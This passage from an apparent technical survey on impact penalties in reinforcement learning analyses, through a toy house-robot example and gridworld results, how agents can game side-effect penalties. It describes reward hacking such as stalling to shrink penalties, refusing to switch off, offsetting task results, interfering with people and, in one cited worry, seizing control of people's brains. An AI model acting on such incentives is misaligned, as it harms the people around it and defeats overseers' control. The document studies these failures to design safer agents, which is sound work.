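A designer might want the penalty to continue until a change is undone if the change does harm for as long as it lasts. For example, an open door lets heat out, and a trolley parked across a corridor blocks everyone who needs to pass. The matched difference gives the robot no reason to undo such changes quickly.

Another reason to penalize temporary effects is that something may stop the robot before it has reversed them. Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the chance that the episode continues. If the run has a 1% chance of ending after each step, the probability that it ends while the door is open on route A is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.096, which equals the plain penalty for that route. For any route, the discounted plain difference equals λ times the expected distance when the run stops, whether through an interruption or at its scheduled end. If interruptions really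 occur at that rate, the penalty for temporary effects is fair because it matches the risk of leaving them in place. This justification doesn't apply if γ is only a setting that makes training work better.

The plain difference can also push an agent towards permanent damage, because discounting leaves a net penalty on changes that are later undone. Suppose a robot can get a cabinet through a doorway in two ways. It can take down a shelf and rebuild it 100 steps later, with a distance of 2 in the meantime, or it can permanently scratch the wall, with a distance of 1. Both changes begin at step 0, and the episode lasts 150 steps. Under the plain difference, the total penalty is 1.27 for the shelf and 1 for the scratch, so the robot scratches the wall if the two plans are otherwise equal. Under the matched difference, the total penalty is 0 for the shelf and 0.22 for the scratch.

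A designer who wants some rent can add it separately:

$$\lambda[\gamma D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t)] + \rho D(s_{t+1})$$

Here ρ is the penalty per step for each unit of distance. Setting it to λ(1 − γ) gives the plain difference again, but the designer can choose another value. This is useful because people often adjust γ to make training work, as Wainwright and Eckersley did. With the plain difference, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97 triples the effective penalty per step. A separate ρ stays fixed when γ changes, and the designer can set it higher for an open gas tap than for an open door.

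## Handling the end of the episode

Over an episode of T steps, the discount-matched difference gives an agent a total penalty of $\lambda\gamma^T D(s_T)$. The size of the penalty therefore depends on when the episode ends and on how the training code treats the last state. A task that never ends has no last state, and the robot can break the vase with no total penalty.

This is because the matched difference has the same form as potential-based reward shaping, which researchers developed to add rewards without changing which policy is best.

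### The invariance theorem

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an early case of careless reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Forbes and colleagues mention another case, in which a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate.

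The same fault appears with current algorithms. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents in two small grid worlds. In one condition, the agents got a bonus for each step closer to the goal and no deduction for steps away from it. They did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs, and after training they went in loops in almost every test episode. When the reward used the same distance as a potential, the trained agents reached the goal in 97% of episodes in one world and 61% in the other.

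The general remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks any function Φ of the state as the potential and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This addition doesn't change which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

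The proof needs only a few lines. Write Q*(s, a) for the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right add and subtract γΦ(s′):

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

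This is the same kind of equation for the new reward, r + F, so the best achievable values under the new reward are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Setting Φ to −λD turns F into the matched difference penalty. With λ = 1, a room with a broken vase has potential −5, so every action the robot can take there is worth 5 more than it would be under the task reward alone. This increase offsets the penalty the robot received when it broke the vase.

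Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive it but uses the potential as its initial estimates. In an endless task, the matched penalty therefore has the same effect as starting the agent with low estimates for states far from the baseline, which the agent then corrects through experience.

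### A task without an end

In an endless task with a bounded distance, the final term vanishes, so every policy that starts at the baseline has a total penalty of zero. A robot that breaks the vase at step 4 loses 4.95 at that step, or 4.75 after discounting. It then gains 0.05 at every later step, which also adds up to 4.75 after discounting. Raising λ doesn't help, because it increases the loss and the later rewards in the same proportion.

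Making the penalty more elaborate doesn't restore its effect either. Forbes and colleagues review extensions of the theorem to potentials that change over time, as with a moving baseline, and to potentials based on the agent's beliefs about a state it can't fully see, as when a robot has to guess whether the vase is broken.

In a long episode, the total penalty is close to what it would be if the episode never ended. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, at which $\gamma^T$ is about 0.04. If the robot's episodes lasted that long, the penalty for the broken vase would be 0.19 instead of 5.

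### Why shaping sets the last potential to zero

Over an episode that ends at step $T$, shaping adds $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The agent can influence only the first term, so shaping can change which goal it prefers. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ and chooses the goal with no reward for any γ above about 0.1.

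Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends there only because it reached a step limit. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Without discounting, any value would work as long as it was the same for all final states.

An impact penalty needs the final term that this rule removes. On route C, where the robot breaks the vase at step 4 and delivers the parcel at step 14, the two treatments of the last state give these results:

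| Step | Penalty term with the real final distance | Penalty term with the final distance set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4: the vase breaks | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| 5 to 13 | +0.05 at each step | +0.05 at each step |
| 14: the episode ends | +0.05 | +5 |
| Discounted total | −4.30 | 0 |
| Return on route C | 2.99 | 7.29 |

Setting the final distance to zero cancels the penalty for breaking the vase, even though the vase is still in pieces. Routes A and B both go back to 6.44, so the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the vase, as it did with no penalty.

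A designer can easily make this mistake by reusing shaping code, because setting the last potential to zero is correct for shaping. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, a 2023 paper, adds the undiscounted change in a potential to the reward in some grid worlds, and one of its potentials is the number of open doors. The agent gains a point for opening a door and loses a point for closing one, which is the opposite sign from an impact penalty. If the final potential keeps its real value, a door left open leaves the agent one point ahead. That leftover point is a fault in shaping, but in an impact penalty the leftover is the only difference between route B and route A.

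Leaving out the penalty on the last step is a different mistake with a similar effect. Grześ once proposed the equivalent for shaping, but later pointed out that it doesn't work because the same differences in potential can occur one step earlier. With an impact penalty, the robot's last action would go unpenalized, even if it broke the vase.

The refund also rewards the agent for ending the episode, however it ends. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect in a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode. Their potential was negative, rose towards zero as the agent approached the goal, and was set to zero at every real ending. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned about 0.5 from the shaping term, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over the first 500,000 training steps, the agents died in 53% of episodes with a straight-line distance as the potential,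 in 29% with a distance that took obstacles into account, and in 22.5% with no shaping. The ranking was the same for agents with a narrower view. Shaping adds the same total to every completed episode, so dying is never the best policy here, and the extra deaths come from how the agents learn. A robot that had broken a vase and was due a refund of 5 might likewise learn, early in training, to end its episodes by falling down the stairs.

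Later shaping methods extend the same protection to more complicated rewards. Forbes and colleagues work with intrinsic motivation, usually a bonus for exploring, and their methods convert almost any such bonus into a form that can't change the optimal policies. In two grid worlds, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases it sped up training. The methods require that a reward not depend on the agent's future actions. A holding penalty meets that condition, so converting it would also remove its influence on the best policy. Forbes and colleagues also describe PIES, a method that gradually reduces the added reward to zero during training. This is harmless for an exploration bonus, but an impact penalty would be gone by the time the agent was ready to use.

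### Stalling

Even with the real final distance, the agent can reduce the penalty by making the episode longer. If the robot on route C stands idle for 100 steps after breaking the vase, its penalty falls from 4.30 to 1.57.

On route C the delay isn't worth it. It also postpones the 10 points for the parcel and costs 0.1 per step, so the robot's return drops from 2.99 to −5.25. Stalling is more attractive when the agent has already collected its reward. Suppose that the robot delivers the parcel and then has to switch itself off to end the episode. Each idle step brings in $\lambda(1-\gamma)D$ from the penalty term and costs the step cost c, so waiting pays whenever

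$$\lambda(1-\gamma)D > c$$

For the vase, the left side of the condition is 0.05 and the right side is 0.1, so the robot switches itself off. If it had done damage worth more than 10, it would wait. The condition doesn't depend on the number of steps already taken, so if waiting one step is worthwhile, waiting another is too, and the robot never switches itself off. With no step penalty, any lasting damage is enough to make it wait forever.

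Raising λ to protect the vase makes stalling more attractive once the vase is broken. When λ is 3, each idle step yields 0.15, more than the step cost.

It's less clear how often such small rewards mislead an agent during training. In 3 of 10 runs by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, agents with a narrow view got stuck in loops and never learned. In those runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, which suggested that the agents were being rewarded for delaying. But when they shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized, 2 of 10 runs still failed, and they leave the cause open.

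### Time limits that cancel the penalty

Many tasks have no natural end, so the designer stops each episode after a set number of steps. A learning algorithm that estimates future reward can treat the stop as a real ending, after which the agent earns nothing. It can also treat the stop as an interruption and add its estimate of the reward the agent would have earned by continuing. This is called bootstrapping.

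Shaping works whether or not the time limit is treated as the end of the episode. Grześ treats it as the end and sets the potential to zero there, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential and bootstrap. Both choices cancel an impact penalty.

With bootstrapping, the cancellation is hard to notice. Suppose a time limit stops the robot after 15 steps, with the vase broken. If the run had continued, the penalty term would have added 0.05 to the reward at every step, and a well-trained estimate of the value of those additions is 5. Discounted over 15 steps, that is 4.30, the same size as the robot's penalty. The algorithm adds this discounted estimate to the rewards the robot has received, which cancels the penalty in the calculation that trains the policy.

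The designer may not notice this, because the recorded rewards still add up to a penalty of 4.30. The designer can check by comparing the algorithm's estimates for two last states that are identical except that the vase is whole in one and broken in the other. If the broken vase raises the estimate by about λD, bootstrapping is cancelling the penalty. Many training programs also rescale rewards during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that this makes such identities only approximate, so the cancellation may be partial in practice.

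To keep the penalty, the designer has to treat the time limit as the actual end of the episode and use the actual final distance. The agent then needs access to the time remaining, because the same broken vase leads to a different penalty with one step left than with ninety.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table gives the penalty for a vase broken at step 4, with λ = 1. The penalty is discounted with γ = 0.99 in every row except the one without discounting. The robot does nothing in any extra steps.

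| Penalty | Episode ends after 15 steps | Ends after 115 steps | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched difference, real final distance | 4.30 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Matched difference, final distance set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference without discounting | 5 | 5 | needs an end |
| Charge at the end, adjusted for discounting | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Plain difference | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

**A fixed horizon without discounting** gives the cleanest result. Every episode lasts the same number of steps, and the penalty term is zero on idle steps. However, the designer has to choose the length in advance, and a robot that finishes early has to wait. Learning can also be harder, as Wainwright and Eckersley found in SafeLife when γ was close to 1.

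A designer who wants both a fixed horizon and discounting can multiply λ by $\gamma^{-T}$ to restore the full penalty. This factor is 1.22 for 20 steps, but about 26 for 324 steps. Breaking the vase would then lose the robot about 128 points at once, compared with the 10 it earns for delivering the parcel, and it would regain most of them in small amounts over the rest of the episode. The total penalty is right, but an agent that is still learning has to estimate it from a large loss and the gains that offset most of it.

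**An explicit charge at the end** comes from splitting the matched difference in two. With the real final distance, the penalty equals the version with the final distance set to zero plus a charge of $\lambda\gamma D(s_T)$ on the last step. By Grześ's result, the zeroed version can't change the best policy, so only the final charge can. The designer can keep the zeroed version to guide learning and set the final charge separately. Charging $\lambda D(s_T)/\gamma^{T-1}$ on the last step offsets the discounting, so breaking the vase lowers the discounted return by 5 however late the episode ends. The deduction before discounting would be 5.76 on route C and 15.72 after 100 idle steps.

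This remedy needs a time limit on the episode, since a robot that never stops never receives the penalty. The code also has to apply the penalty however the episode ends, including when the robot crashes or runs out of time. If one kind of ending avoids the penalty, the robot has an incentive to end the episode that way after doing damage.

The plain difference needs no final charge. Parr (2024) notes in *Shaping* that people who use shaping sometimes skip the discount, and Grześ shows that shaping without it isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. This is useful for an impact penalty, because the penalty keeps its effect in an endless task. Once the vase is broken, waiting doesn't reduce the penalty, and estimating the future beyond a time limit doesn't cancel it.

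Krakovna and colleagues used nearly the same weighting in their 2020 method, which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible. As Naiff and Goel present it, the method gives the agent's ability to do those tasks full weight in a terminal state and a weight of 1 − γ in every other state. Applying these weights to a distance gives γ times the total of the plain difference, or 4.75 for the vase.

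The plain difference penalizes temporary changes for as long as they last and gives the agent an incentive to postpone permanent damage. Breaking the vase at step 104 instead of step 4 would incur a penalty of 1.76.

The last state should keep its real distance. If the code sets that distance to zero, the robot on route C gets back 4.34 of its 4.80 penalty. Time limits can also cause trouble, even when a change is reversible. If the run stops with the door open and the algorithm bootstraps, its estimate may credit the robot for closing the door later, which the robot never does.

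## Choosing the state to compare with

So far, only the robot has moved anything in its house, so comparing with the initial state has given the same result as comparing with the state the house would be in without the robot. The two states differ once someone else lives there and moves things.

### The initial state

The initial state is the easiest baseline, because the agent needs only a record of it and no model of the world. Krakovna and colleagues expect it to work well where the agent is the only source of change. In other environments, the agent is also penalized for changes made by people or natural processes. Turner and colleagues give the moving hands of a clock as an example.

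The clock doesn't affect the robot's choices, because the movement of its hands adds the same amount to the penalty on every route. The problem, called interference, is that an agent can lower its penalty by preventing changes that would otherwise happen.

Suppose the owner is about to eat the lunch on the kitchen table. An eaten lunch counts as distance 2, and a plate in the wrong place counts as distance 1. The robot passes the table on route A and can spend two extra steps, at a cost of 0.2, hiding the plate in a cupboard. With λ at 1 and no discounting, its options are:

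| What the robot does | Penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the plate alone, and the owner eats | 2 | 6.0 |
| Hides the plate and leaves it hidden | 1 | 6.8 |
| Hides the plate and puts it back once the owner has given up | 0 | 7.6 |

The robot's best plan is to put the plate back, because this cancels the penalty for hiding it. Since the change is temporary, the difference penalty adds up to zero, even though the owner goes hungry. A holding penalty would at least penalize each step that the plate spent in the cupboard.

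Interference can also arise without an explicit comparison with the initial state. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for keeping future tasks possible, which gives it a reason to stop other people from making those tasks harder. They add a baseline policy to remove that incentive.

### The world without the agent

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The owner eats lunch in that world too, so a robot that leaves the plate alone stays at distance 0 and keeps its full return of 8.

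"Never acted" can mean that nobody ever turned the agent on, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, or that the agent is present and takes the no-op at every step, as in Krakovna's. Lindner and colleagues point out that these can differ because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. For example, a robot standing idle in a corridor still makes people walk round it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish the two by giving the world without an agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those for any of the agent's actions. They use the value of that world as the threshold below which an agent has done harm.

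Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for simulating this baseline and left it to later work to do without one.

Even with a perfect model, random events cause a problem. Suppose the owner eats lunch on half of all days, and the simulation draws its own random numbers. The real and simulated owners then behave differently half the time, so a robot that never touches the plate has an expected penalty of 1. If the simulated owner has skipped lunch, the robot can lower its penalty by hiding the real owner's lunch, so it again has an incentive to interfere. Using the same random events in both worlds avoids this, but that is possible only in a simulator, not in a real house.

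Lindner and colleagues describe a more severe version of the problem in chaotic environments, where any ordinary movement eventually changes details such as the weather. Every action then appears to have a large impact, and a λ low enough to let the agent act may be too low to prevent real damage. They take up Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over everything else that could happen, instead of comparing two particular histories. In 2021 they knew of no implementation of this approach.

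Inaction is also not always safe. When an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, the car will soon crash if the agent does nothing. The wreck then has distance 0 from the inaction state, and the agent is penalized for keeping the car on the road.

### Why the sum still cancels

The inaction baseline moves as time passes. Write $b_t$ for the baseline state at time t, and $D_t(s) = d(s, b_t)$ for the distance from it. The discount-matched charge becomes

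$$\gamma D_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - D_t(s_t)$$

Adding these up with their discount weights gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t[\gamma D_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - D_t(s_t)] = \gamma^T D_T(s_T) - D_0(s_0)$$

The terms cancel as they did with a fixed baseline. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proves the corresponding result for potentials that change over time, provided that each state's potential is evaluated at the time the agent is in that state.

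Code can easily break this condition by computing the baseline once per step and comparing both states with it. Suppose the robot hides the plate at step 3, the simulated owner eats lunch at step 8, and the robot puts the plate back at step 12, when the real owner has gone. Without discounting, the charges are:

| Step | What happens | Each state compared with its own baseline | Both states compared with the new baseline |
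|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | the robot hides the plate | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | the simulated owner eats | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | the robot puts the plate back | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 | 0 |

At step 8 the robot does nothing to the plate, but the baseline changes, and its distance from the real kitchen rises from 1 to 3. The correct formula penalizes that rise, which leaves the robot with a penalty of 2 for the lunch that the owner missed. The faulty version does not count the rise, because the real kitchen did not change during the step.

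Wiewiora shows that shaping rewards with a potential is equivalent to changing the learner's starting estimates. Devlin and Kudenko also show that this equivalence fails once the potential changes over time, because no starting estimate can reflect later changes in the baseline.

The agent also has to keep track of time, because the uneaten lunch is at distance 0 before step 8 and at distance 2 after it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) suggests two ways to avoid this. A designer can draw one baseline state at random from a simulated run without the agent, or compute a single penalty at the start by simulating the agent's policy and inaction side by side.

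### Starting again after every action

Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. With this baseline, the agent gets a penalty of 2 for opening and closing the door and a penalty of 1 for leaving it open.

In a house where nothing else moves, a no-op leaves the state as it is, so the total without discounting is

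$$\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(s_{t+1}, s_t)$$

This is the length of the path the robot has taken through the possible states of the house. The difference penalty is the straight-line distance between the path's start and end. If the robot opens a door and then closes it, the path length is 2 and the difference penalty is 0.

Penalizing the change in the stepwise distance would restore the refund, but the terms would cancel and leave only the effect of the last action in the total. On route C, the robot would receive a penalty of 5 when it broke the vase at step 4. At step 5 the vase would be broken with or without the latest action, so the stepwise distance would fall to 0 and the robot would get the 5 back. The total penalty would be zero on all three routes.

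In its usual form, the stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to interfere with its owner's lunch, because the owner eats whether or not the robot takes its next step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it avoids repeated penalties and does not penalize inaction.

Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. A designer who uses the initial state assumes that people had already arranged things well when the agent started. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that they would have gone on doing so without the agent. One who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that people keep rearranging things in response to the agent, and that the agent shouldn't resist this. The robot therefore isn't penalized under the stepwise baseline for the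 owner's reactions to what it does. This seems fair when the owner decides to redecorate, but it also lets the robot bring about a change by getting the owner to make it. A designer can limit this only by simulating the later effects of each action.

The no-op is a weaker reference point when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but it is specific to driving, and they see no easy way to define such a default for every task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a default policy, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call finding safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

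### The Sushi and Vase gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues built two small worlds to separate these incentives. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. When the dish reaches the end, a hungry person eats it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there by stepping onto the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt, or by another route of the same length.

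In Vase, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone. The agent loses no reward per step in either world.

They trained agents by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without exploration, and averaged the results over 20 runs. For each penalty they tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. They tested each baseline with several distance measures: unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline state), relative reachability (how many other states have become harder to reach) and attainable utility (how far the agent's ability to earn other rewards has changed).

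| World and distance measure | Initial state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | takes the dish | leaves the dish | leaves the dish |
| Sushi, unreachability | leaves the dish | leaves the dish | leaves the dish |
| Vase, measures that charge for taking the vase off | vase stays safe | usually puts the vase back | vase stays safe |
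| Vase, undiscounted measures that count only losses | vase stays safe | vase stays safe | vase stays safe |

An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired one. Adding either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty, with the initial state as baseline, lowered the Sushi score to 0.

Unreachability avoided this only because the agent can't return the belt to its initial state, whatever it does. The penalty was always at its maximum, so interfering couldn't reduce it, just as the robot can't reduce its penalty for the clock.

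In Vase, the agents that scored 0 took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on to break, which is called offsetting. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. One measure, a discounted attainable utility that counts only losses, led to offsetting in only some runs, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to convergence problems. The undiscounted measures that count only losses gave no penalty for taking the vase off, because the agent could put it back, so there was nothing to offset.

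These worlds show the direction of an incentive but reveal little about its size. Once the agent has its 50 points, nothing else in Vase affects its reward, so even a tiny penalty determines what it does next. In Sushi, the two routes are equally long, so a tiny penalty also determines which one the agent takes. Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife measures interference in a busier world.

Krakovna and colleagues also penalized the distance at every step, so these results for the initial-state and inaction baselines are about holding penalties. The offsetting incentive in Vase also occurs with the difference penalty, because an intact vase still differs from a broken one at step 20 and the agent is penalized for that final difference. The interference in Sushi also occurs if the episode lasts long enough for the person to eat.

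### Carrying the parcel back

Offsetting has not come up in the robot's errand so far, because the distance ignored the parcel and the episode ended on delivery. In this version, moving the parcel counts as a distance of 2, and the robot can keep acting after delivery until it switches itself off. Nobody else would have moved the parcel, so the initial state and the inaction baseline give the same result.

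The robot takes route A and collects its 10 points. It can then switch itself off immediately, or first carry the parcel back to where it found it. If it carries the parcel back, it loses 1 point for the 10 steps and gets a refund of 2 points. These figures leave out the step for switching off, for which the robot loses the same amount in both plans.

| After delivery | Task return | Penalty | Return |
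|---|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Carries the parcel back first | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |

So the robot takes the parcel away again. The stepwise baseline prevents this, because the trip back adds another 2 to the penalty.

A smaller λ would also work here. The robot gains from the trip back only if 2λ is more than 1, while it spares the vase and shuts the door whenever λ is above 0.1. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.5 therefore gives the desired behaviour. That range depends on the length of the trip. If the robot could return the parcel in two steps, it would do so at any λ above 0.1, and no λ would protect both the vase and the delivery.

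*Worrying about the Vase*, an early discussion of impact penalties, attributes offsetting to distances that penalize saving a vase as much as breaking one. Penalizing only losses would help with a rescued vase, but not with the parcel if its old position counts as a loss. A designer could exclude the parcel from the distance, as in the earlier examples, but it is harder to deal with changes that follow from the task and that nobody thought to exclude.

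### Paying for the result

Some offsetting is desirable. Closing the door undoes the robot's own earlier action, which is the behaviour the refund is meant to encourage. The stepwise baseline removes the reason to close the door as well as the reason to return the parcel.

Krakovna's post describes a trade-off between the stepwise and inaction baselines. With the stepwise baseline, an agent can be penalized for later harm only when it sets the harm in motion. A car that accelerates towards a red light is penalized at that point for the pedestrian it is predicted to hit, and it gets no reward for braking afterwards. The inaction baseline rewards braking, but it also rewards undoing the task.

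She proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward, so that the designer rewards the agent for a state in which the task is complete rather than for completing it. In Vase, this means rewarding the agent for an intact vase instead of for lifting it off the belt. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but they can reasonably be expected to say what the task is meant to achieve.

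The answer works in the parcel example. Suppose the robot receives its 10 points when it switches itself off, and only if the parcel is then in the right place. Leaving the parcel there still gives a return of 6. Carrying it back gives −3, because the robot has taken 30 steps for no reward. Giving the robot 10 points on delivery and deducting them if the parcel leaves again has the same effect and provides earlier feedback.

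The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let R be the reward, m the distance that the task adds, and a and b the step costs of doing the task and undoing it. The task is worth doing if

$$R > a + \lambda m$$

and worth undoing if

$$\lambda m > R + b$$

The two can't both be true, since a and b are at least zero. Without discounting, any reward large enough to make the robot deliver the parcel is therefore also large enough to make it leave the parcel there.

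The argument requires the reward to cover everything that the refund covers. Suppose the parcel contains medicine, and the owner would have stayed ill without it. The owner's recovery then adds 3 to the distance. The robot keeps its 10 points if the box stays in place, so it can take the medicine out before the owner gets to it and avoid adding the 3. Lindner and colleagues make the general point that assigning a reward to every consequence is impossible in all but simple tasks.

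They raise three objections to Krakovna's answer:

- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue the completed state and ignore the side effects that come with it.
- Some tasks have no completed state and earn rewards as they go along.
- An agent that keeps earning rewards after completing the task has a reason to avoid being shut down.

The objection about shutdown is right if the designer rewards the completed state at every step. At 0.5 per step, the robot would gain a net 0.4 for each step it stayed on beside the delivered parcel, so it would never switch itself off. A single reward at the end avoids this. It also weakens the objection about high rewards, because it doesn't have to be larger than the reward that got the parcel delivered. The objection about tasks without a completed state still stands, because a robot that patrols a building, for example,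 has no final state to reward.

If the designer can't change the reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the robot delivers the parcel, the new baseline has the parcel staying where it was delivered, so the robot gains nothing by taking it back.

Restarting the baseline needs care with a difference penalty. On route C, the robot reaches the delivery at distance 7, with 5 for the vase and 2 for the parcel, and the restart brings the distance to 0. If the code treats that as an ordinary fall in distance, it gives back all 7 points, and the robot ends up with no penalty for breaking the vase. The code has to start a new sum at that moment without giving any points back. The robot's penalty is then 7 on route C and 2 on route A, and carrying the parcel back would add another 2. The robot also has to close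 the door before it delivers the parcel, because closing it later would count as a new change.

Lindner and colleagues propose a different way to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting. They use a causal graph and define the consequences of the task as whatever the goal state causes. The delivery causes the owner's recovery, so the robot should not undo it. The robot may close the door, because opening it was only a means to the delivery. This method depends on having such a graph, and they leave open how to handle tasks without a distinct goal state. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

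### Repairs by other people

Under the difference penalty, the agent gets back what it lost for a side effect once that effect is undone, no matter who undoes it. It can therefore benefit from repairs made by people who share its surroundings.

Suppose the owner comes home at step 15 and shuts the door if it is open. On route A, the robot spends a step closing the door itself and ends with 8.0. If it leaves the door open instead, it finishes one step earlier, the owner closes the door, and the robot ends with 8.1. The penalty is zero either way, so the robot leaves the door for the owner to close.

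The same reasoning applies to larger damage. Suppose the owner has probability p of replacing a broken vase before the episode ends. The expected penalty on route C is then 5(1 − p), so the more likely the owner is to replace the vase, the less reason the robot has to avoid breaking it. Route C is worth half a point more than route A before the penalty, so the robot breaks the vase whenever p is above 0.9.

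Refunds for other people's repairs can also be useful, because they give the robot a reason to report damage that it can't mend. Sending a message that takes one step loses the robot 0.1 points, and a repair by the owner may bring back several. But the refund is just as large if the robot blocks the owner's way until the repair is done. *low impact versus low side effects* describes an extreme version of this worry, in which an AI's easiest way to get closer to its baseline is to take control of everyone's brains.

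A designer could refund only the repairs that the agent makes itself. The agent would then need to know who caused each change. It would also have a reason to keep the owner away from the open door until it could close the door itself and get the refund.

Another option is to include people's time in the distance. In the world without the robot, the owner spends the evening reading. If the owner instead spends an hour of it mopping up after the robot, the floor returns to its baseline, but the robot is still penalized at the end for the lost hour.

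## Choosing what counts as a change

The owner's lost hour affects the penalty only if the designer includes it in the distance. When two states differ only in ways that the distance leaves out, they are equally far from the baseline, so the robot can move from one to the other without a penalty and has no reason to move back. By choosing a distance, the designer decides which side effects the robot has an incentive to undo and how completely it must undo them.

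### Counting features

The examples so far have used a feature distance. The designer lists features of the house, gives feature i a weight $w_i$, and adds up the weights of the features that differ from the baseline:

$$D(s) = \sum_i w_i \cdot [\text{feature } i \text{ differs from the baseline}]$$

With a weight of 1 for the door and 5 for the vase, an open door gives 1 + 0 = 1 and a broken vase gives 0 + 5 = 5. A scratched table gives 0, because the table isn't on the list.

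Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the list enormous. They would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI could hardly take control of much without disturbing some of them. Write $V_w$ for the values of all these variables in a world w, and X for the event that the AI is on. One of their measures of impact is

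$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

Suppose the door and the vase are the only variables. Without the robot, the house certainly has a shut door and a whole vase, and after route C it certainly doesn't, so R = |0 − 1| = 1. A door left open also gives 1, while a one-in-five chance of breaking the vase gives 0.2. This version therefore measures how much the robot shifts the probabilities, regardless of how bad the change is. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

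The designer has to leave out variables that depend too directly on the AI being on, such as its own electricity use. Even a long list has a limit, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, because an extremely powerful AI could set every variable to whatever value it wanted. They want the penalty to stop such an AI before it begins any sweeping change. A difference penalty weakens that protection, because an AI that restored every listed variable at the end would cancel all the penalties it had received along the way.

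### Measuring the way back

A designer who doesn't want to write a list can measure how hard it would be to return. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$\text{reach}(x, y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N}\right]$$

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and $\gamma_r$ is the measure's own discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. When $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is the agent's highest probability of ever reaching y.

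In the calculations that follow, the house has four states, one for each combination of door (open or shut) and vase (whole or broken). The robot's position isn't part of the state. The robot can open the door, shut it or break the vase, each in one step. The baseline b is the initial state.

**Unreachability** is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

$$d(s, b) = 1 - \text{reach}(s, b)$$

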